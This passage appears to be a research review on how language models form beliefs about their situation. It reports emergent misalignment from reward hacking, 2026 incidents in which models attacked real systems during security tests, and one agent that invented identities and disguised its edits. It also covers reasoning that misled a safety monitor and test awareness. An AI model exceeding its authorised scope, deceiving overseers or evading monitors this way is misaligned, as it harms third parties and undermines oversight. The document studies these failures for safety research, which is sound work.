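They then tried to give the permission in advance. Before the coding problems, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own hacks. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without these documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

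The cue explanation predicts this, because there was no instruction to remove before the test. It would also make sense if a general opinion about hacking, which belongs to the stored world model, has less influence than a description of the current task. Jose and Stastny instead think there were too few documents to overcome an association between hacking and bad character that the model had learned from its original training text.

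Another of their experiments is harder to explain by cues. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to hack gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Since no special instruction separated training from testing, the effect of learning to hack must have depended on what the model had come to associate with hacking.

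### Inferring a century from bird names

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the description. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published cases in which the model seemed to infer one. A model trained on outdated bird names acted as if it were in the nineteenth century (recounted in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). An old bird name is a clue to when the writer lived, even though it doesn't state a date.

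The same work included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Betley and colleagues gave these answers a distinctive format and mixed the 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many people like Wagner, but few fit all 90 answers. When Dubiński and colleagues later used this format to ask models trained this way for their name, 31% of the answers were "Hitler".

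The models had apparently combined separate clues into something that no single example stated, much as a reader does when building a situation model. But the result may not have been new. Language models already know a great deal about the nineteenth century and about Hitler, so training may have made their stored knowledge of a period or character more active without building a representation of a particular situation.

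Unexpected side effects don't always have such an obvious interpretation. Ye and colleagues automatically produced 6,575 sets of training data that read like ordinary examples but changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. Machine-learning researchers who read examples predicted the change correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model did so in 86%. Some of these changes may come from statistical links between texts that no account of a situation would capture.

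### An interpretation need not be a situation model

Reversing the meaning of a model's instructions often doesn't reverse their effect, though it should if the model represented the situation they describe. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler character by training it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, most copies rarely or never gave the character's name, but they gave it almost every time when the original instruction was restored. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the character back in many answers. Tan and colleagues similarly found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model they had inoculated while training it on insecure code.

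Instructions can also raise misalignment without repeating the exact words used in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training instructions contained an invented word for a special setting. Outside the area of the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.17 with a plain instruction, 0.37 with one that mentioned a "quarantine" mode, and 0.33 with one that mentioned a "simulation" mode. Neither of the last two instructions contained the invented word.

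A model might therefore be responding to a general resemblance in topic, which does not depend on exact wording or on the word "never". Two studies of internal activity fit this idea. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation produced. This closeness predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts did. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code gave fewer harmful answers when a question produced internal activity further from the activity produced by the training data. Both results are correlations, and neither study changed the activity to test whether the behaviour would change too.

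The training method also affects how crude a cue the model learns. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. Restoring the instruction later produced 21.6% misaligned answers if the false answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. In the second case, instructions with a harmless or opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers. Companies' reinforcement learning also trains models on their own attempts, so experiments that use answers from other sources may exaggerate the problem.

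None of these designs tests whether the model represents who is involved and what would follow from its actions. Researchers could test this by changing one fact in the description and keeping the rest. In one version of the security-class examples, the teacher would show the insecure code to students. In another, the teacher would also install it on a hospital's computers. Both versions mention a class and ask for the same code, so if the protection comes only from a cue or from the request itself, it should be about equally strong in both. If the model represents what will happen to the code, emergent misalignment should return in the hospital version.

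The researchers would also need to predict what kind of misalignment returns. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave very differently. The hospital version gives a model a reason to help a user who endangers patients but no reason to deceive that user, who asked for the security holes.

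## Incidents and tests in which a model misjudged where it was

A model that mistook a hospital's computers for a classroom exercise could do harm while following its instructions. Something similar happened in 2026, when several companies found that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September.

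### What Anthropic told its models

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet accessible, and the prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The report covers seven runs in four incidents, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In three of the incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had failed to get the flag from its intended target or could no longer reach that target.

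| Model | How it described its targets | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | The model stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (the run studied most closely) | Real, but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

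The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published harmful software in a public library so that its fictional target would install it, and 15 outside systems did. At the start it had good reason to expect a simulation, because the prompt described one and such exercises often contain realistic details. Soon after getting online, it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. One step later it concluded the internet was probably simulated.

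Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a first report from July, gives the model's reasons for thinking its setting was fake. The model did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identity, and the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The organisations were genuine and the year was correct. The model's stored world model probably ended before 2026, which would make the true date look fake.

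To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each computer response from the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The fresh copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, and a reasoner who trusts that statement should doubt each sign of reality more. But many signs together should overcome the doubt. Suppose you are 99% sure that you are in a simulation, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the probability that the internet is real is about 91%. In practice the probability would be lower, because a single very good replica could produce all ten signs, but it should still rise as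 the signs accumulate.

Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems after it settled on its plan. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after it settled on the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, out of almost 1,900, and was near zero when the model published the software.

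The internal research model examined the question much more thoroughly, running tests and writing about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real before concluding that it was in a sealed replica. It had interpreted 31% of the evidence as indicating that the internet was real, while a fresh copy interpreted 66% that way. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped on its own. This may have been luck, since in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

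In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models believed that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew the claim about what the models believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, because the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models in these incidents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

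### Similar cases at other organisations

Irregular, the outside firm that built Anthropic's exercises, also ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta entered real companies' systems. Google confirmed three such cases, all from May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google thinks its Gemini model mistook the companies for authorised targets and stopped once it determined they were real. Google does not consider this misalignment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. A shared name had also misled Opus 4.7.

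Google's explanation resembles the one Anthropic gave in July and revised after further experiments. Gemini stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic's research model also stopped and then rarely stopped in replays.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. It also described the break-in as similar to those at other companies, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In these remarks, Meta explained how the model got online, but not whether the model thought its target was simulated, authorised or neither.

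The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access, and nobody wrongly told them they were offline. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer project's maintainer to accept harmful code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

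In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended scope. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. The case does show that Mythos 5 could behave this way without being told anything false about the internet.

### Would a correct situation model have stopped them?

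The models may have had acceptable aims but a wrong situation model, in which case correcting it should have stopped the attacks. Or they may have been reckless and would have continued even after the correction. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic edited the evidence available to the model and replayed the runs from chosen points.

Opus 4.7 did not think its target was simulated. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of its answers also claimed it had permission. In unaltered replays, it took some action against the real system 69% of the time, and adding a record that showed the company was years old barely changed this rate (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, with nearly all of those cases limited to reading, and a direct ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

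So Opus 4.7's situation model was right about where it was but wrong about who had agreed to the attack. Correcting the second point mostly stopped the behaviour, which supports the first diagnosis. However, the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always admitted it had none, so it could have corrected the mistake itself.

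The research model stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when the statement called the environment simulated. After Anthropic added an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of losing its original target.

Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to explain with the first diagnosis. Anthropic replayed the incident with added signs that the internet was real, placed just before the model committed to its plan. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had without them. Only an outright statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22%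 of the replays with that statement it looked for a simulated route instead.

That last result also counts against the second diagnosis in its pure form, because certainty did change what Mythos 5 did. It helps to separate two quantities. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its target being real, and t the probability at which it would stop. The model carries on as long as

p < t

A wrong situation model makes p, the estimated probability that the target is real, too low, and recklessness makes t, the probability at which the language model would stop, too high. Mythos 5 seems to have had both problems. In one follow-up conversation, it said that it would not act against a real target and put the chance that this one was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge, lowered it to 1 or 2%, and still meant to continue. A careful person would not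 attack a computer with even a 1 or 2% chance of belonging to a stranger. Biased reasoning can also hide recklessness, because a model that lowers p whenever it gets close to t never has to stop.

Even a correct description may not restrain Mythos 5 for long. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

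Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was fake, which was true in those cases. Training also affects what a model does in a given situation, as in the experiments on permission to cheat. In a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's models, eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs.

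### Testing whether a model stays within its limits

The attack that Anthropic simulated had become public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible security task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public version's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

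This is a large improvement on the test, but a model could score zero either because it respects limits or because it recognises the trap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety testing, warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the system card also describes worse results from independent simulated tests, in which Astra created fake identities and tried to get harmful code into shared software.

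Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Astra showed awareness that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. That figure does not measure how often this awareness changed Astra's behaviour. OpenAI similarly distinguishes "metagaming", which is written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

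A model that suspects a test may behave more carefully because it thinks someone is grading its conduct, which would make its score look too good. It may also see no harm in an attack because it thinks nothing around it is real, and then its score may look too bad.

Anthropic found the second pattern in a simulated version of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three did so only when their reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people or accounts it encountered as bots or actors.

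The two newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did, so both p and t seem to have improved. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the program running the test actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. The models were also right that the environment was fake, which makes their harmful acts less worrying than the same acts would be if they had been mistaken. But a model that mistook the real internet for a simulation would have the same permissive attitude there.

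### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

Mythos 5 may have called its surroundings simulated because it believed they were, or because saying so let it continue the task, and the sentence would look the same either way. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

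Anthropic also looked for the belief in the model's internal activity, using a tool that describes this activity in writing. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated apparently misled another model too. Anthropic ran the transcript through a language model that it uses to monitor for dangerous behaviour, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

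Case reports like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Anthropic found four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Very few of those runs can have combined an exercise where the model was stuck with an accidental internet connection, so the total is almost no help in estimating how often a model in that position would misbehave. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are closer to a usable rate, but they cover a single exercise with some safety filters switched off.

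The replays provide better evidence of cause, since Anthropic changed one thing at a time. But each began with hours of the model's earlier behaviour in the context window, and in the longer ones a language model made up the computers' responses. The replays can show what would have stopped a model near the point of attack, but not what it would have done if the prompt had been accurate from the start.

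## Predicting behaviour in a setting nobody has tested

Anthropic could replay its incidents because they had already happened. A developer about to release a language model has to predict what it will do in settings where nobody has yet observed it. One way is to extrapolate from tests that resemble the new setting, assuming that the language model will behave as it did in them. The other is to work out what situation model it will form in the new setting and how it behaves when it has a situation model of that kind. Extrapolation needs only records of behaviour. The second method needs more information, but it could work even for a setting that resembles none of the tests.

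### Extrapolating from past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether they could predict a model's misbehaviour before its release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then compared the counts with those from real conversations after the model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases.

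When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the replays were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change, and they beat that assumption mainly where a rate had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able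 to fix.

The method works because most new users ask for much the same things as earlier ones. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reports in a blog post that forecasts from WildChat were worst where current use differed most from it, especially in technical work and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen if a model's abilities changed suddenly, such as when it gains a new tool.

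Rare failures are another difficulty, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that estimated failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from a single batch of 1,024 labelled runs. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a batch of that size has only about a 3% chance of containing any failures to count. These methods can estimate how often a system fails on a known kind of task, but the rate may be different on a new kind.

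### Predicting through the situation model

Let m be a situation model that the system might form. The probability of an act in a given setting is then

P(act | setting) = Σₘ P(m | setting) × P(act | m)

For each possible m, you multiply the probability that the system forms m in this setting by the probability that the system performs the act once it has formed m. Then you add up the results.

Suppose a language model acts recklessly in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and 30% of those it takes to be simulated. In testing, it takes 5% of runs to be simulated, so its overall rate of reckless behaviour is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. In a new setting, unfamiliar company names and an unexpected date lead it to take 60% of runs to be simulated, and the overall rate rises to 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.4%. The model's disposition hasn't changed, since the 1% and 30% rates are the same. A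 developer who extrapolated from the tests would have forecast 2.45%.

These numbers are invented, and real systems' behaviour depends on m to varying degrees. If a system acts the same way whatever it thinks of its situation, m can be ignored. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models tested. For other behaviour the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study where reasoning about being tested had little effect on models' answers, and another where it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

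The formula also assumes that the setting affects the act only through m, and this can be false.

- The system may never form a stable situation model. CodeLlama, for example, seemed to gather facts about a box only when a question mentioned it, so different questions about one text could produce incompatible pictures.
- Its aims may shift with the situation. Two settings can present the same facts while the instructions in one of them make the system care more about finishing the task.
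- The plan may shape the situation model. Mythos 5 became less willing to admit that its target might be real once it had settled on attacking it.

A forecaster can also miss a situation model that nobody has thought of, as a visitor to the regatta might never consider that the prize depends on a number drawn from a hat.

### One belief and many decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a simple version of this approach, in which m is a single number: the probability z that a language model seems to give to some fact. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, three questions asked how likely the fact was and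 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For decisions with stated odds or costs, they used

logit P(yes) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

Here logit p is log(p / (1 − p)), and τ is the probability above which "yes" is the better choice. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when z is above 1/3, so τ is 1/3. The number α measures a general leaning towards "yes", and β measures how sharply the answer changes at the threshold. The comparison of p with t in the last section has the same form but no randomness.

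For the most capable models, the predictions ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two areas and applied it to the third, and when they applied it to a way of posing the decision that it had not been fitted on. Weaker models were much harder to predict. They often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. For the best models, asking for the probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

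The inferred belief was less stable than this may suggest. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. So a forecaster may need to consider several values of m even for one setting. A single probability is also far simpler than a situation model that includes people, causes and goals.

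### Asking for an explanation

A language model's explanation of one answer may help people predict its answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 didn't give it. On yes-or-no questions like these, people's predictions from GPT-4's explanations were right 81% to 84% of the time. Explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to more accurate predictions.

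Those figures don't show how well people would have done without the explanation. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), therefore compare predictions made with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with other language models as the predictors. If A is the predictors' accuracy, their measure is

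gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.30. The 18 models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

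The paired questions in that study were very similar, such as two about patients who differed only in age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at open-ended prompts on which models had made mistakes or behaved oddly. Explanations from two Qwen models didn't improve predictions on these prompts. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A setting nobody has tested is more like these prompts than like the paired questions.

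### Asking for a forecast

A developer could instead ask the language model what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as their second letter. Llama was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. The advantage disappeared when the question was whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts, and the trained models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the main character of a story. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation for such an advantage, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each is most similar to itself.

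Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour that matters more for safety, including flattery, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They measured how often 12 models showed this behaviour across nine sets of tests, then compared several forecasts of which situations would produce it most often.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
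| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions about themselves seem to have described AI assistants in general, but more favourably. Their estimates of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent. The largest models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than smaller ones.

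This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations contain something that other models' explanations lack. But their models were explaining an answer to a nearly identical question, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict their own behaviour, which is what a forecast for a new setting requires. The best method in the table can't be used in a new setting, because it requires other models to have been tested in the same situations. It also failed on one set of agent tasks where models differ a lot, with a correlation of −0.09.

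Further training can also change P(act | m) in the formula, so an old estimate may not apply to an updated model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one of 24 traits in a model and measured the effect on the others. The best forecast of these side effects came from doing the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, working only from descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35. Some side effects were hard to foresee. For example, training models to be cooperative also made them comply more with harmful requests.

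### What the chain of thought reveals

To use the formula, a forecaster needs evidence about m. The obvious source is the chain of thought, which is useful only as far as it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which models that used a hint mentioned it in only 1% to 20% of cases, and another in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. Models acknowledged cues in a user's message more readily than cues in a tool's output. This makes forecasting harder, because an agent learns about an unfamiliar setting largely through tools. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer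 reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could decode a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions that mostly required recall. On hard questions, the text more often seemed to show real reasoning.

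An unfaithful chain of thought may still contain useful information. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained copies of two small reasoning models to predict, from a single chain of thought, whether the original model would repeat its answer and which parts of the prompt the answer depended on. The copies predicted better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text as ordinary English. But the copies had learned from many reruns of the original model and needed some further training before they worked on a new set of problems, so the method is less useful where there are no runs to learn from.

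A model's omissions are harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Anyone who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Asking afterwards, though, may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

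### Notes, probes and changes to the setting

Notes like those GPT-6 Astra wrote in games can be better evidence than a chain of thought when the system needs them to remember what it has learned. If the notes are a program, a forecaster can run it on a situation the system hasn't reached and see what the system should expect there. But the program may not show what the system will try to achieve, and a capable system may keep much of its knowledge outside the notes.

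Probes might reveal a belief that the system never writes down, but it is hard to check whether they are right. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity. They scored each method by how often it ranked a run with the sign above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median score of 0.66. The best method of another kind, which translates internal activity into likely words, reached 0.72. These were the best of many variants, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

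However, Donnelly and colleagues built their tools on the original Qwen model, before it learned to use the sign, which made the task harder. The trained model also responded mainly to exam-like questions. It marked nearly every multiple-choice knowledge question but almost none of the tasks it carried out as an agent, even when the prompt called them an evaluation. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe could have detected what Mythos 5 believed about its target.

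Researchers can change a setting and observe how a model responds without access to its internal activity. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features independently in 11 simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. The features included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and its users' goals, and the date. They measured how much each feature changed the odds of an unsanctioned act, such as hiding a message. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, and a 33% rate to 50%.

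How a model's behaviour changes between conditions is more informative than a single rate. Suppose a model rarely interferes when people try to shut it down. It may care little about its survival, or it may just leave human procedures alone. Both explanations fit the low rate, but they lead to different forecasts for a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. If the model's behaviour depends on whether interference could succeed, it is probably responding to the threat itself.

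The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid acts that people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. Features that should matter to a system pursuing a goal explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features. A forecast based only on what the system stood to gain would therefore miss a lot, including the effect of telling it not to misbehave.

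All of these experiments are tests, which makes it hard to measure the part of the formula that covers what a model does when it thinks the situation is real. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work, and it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It might not have recognised the tests while working. But if a model does take 99% of 1,000 runs to be tests, only 10 runs show what it does otherwise. A failure rate of 1% would produce no failures in those 10 runs about 90% of the time. More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that developers probably don't yet use models for many high-stakes tasks, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the task looked.

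### Are better model-builders harder to predict?

A system that relies on habit mostly repeats what it has done before, but one that can model a new setting well may find a plan there that it has never used. Its past behaviour could therefore become a worse guide as its abilities improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more often when they reason for longer. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI said its existing tests had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused use of the model and concluded that tests should match the length and variety of real runs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects some failures to appear only once a model meets the full range of real use.

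But a system that models its setting correctly is constrained by the same facts as everyone else. Suppose a coach has to choose between two rowers, Billy and Elaine, for a race. If you know that the coach wants to win and has heard about Elaine's injured shoulder, you can predict that the coach will pick Billy, even if you have never seen this coach choose before. You could not do that if the coach chose by some private habit or had misunderstood which rower was injured, because you would have to guess the habit or the mistake. The results from Smolin and Wilder support this reply, since the more capable models made the decisions that followed most closely from a single belief.

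However, the facts don't determine what the coach wants. A coach who has secretly bet against the crew will use the same situation model to choose Elaine. You also can't predict everything the coach might do from the facts you know. A coach who knows the river better than you may win by sending the crew down a channel you have never noticed, a route you wouldn't have predicted even if you had predicted the win. In the Mythos 5 incident, everyone knew that the model was trying to find the flag, and the harm came from how it tried to get it. Smolin and Wilder's questions named the available choices, so they don't test whether an inferred belief predicts behaviour as well when the system has to think of its own options.
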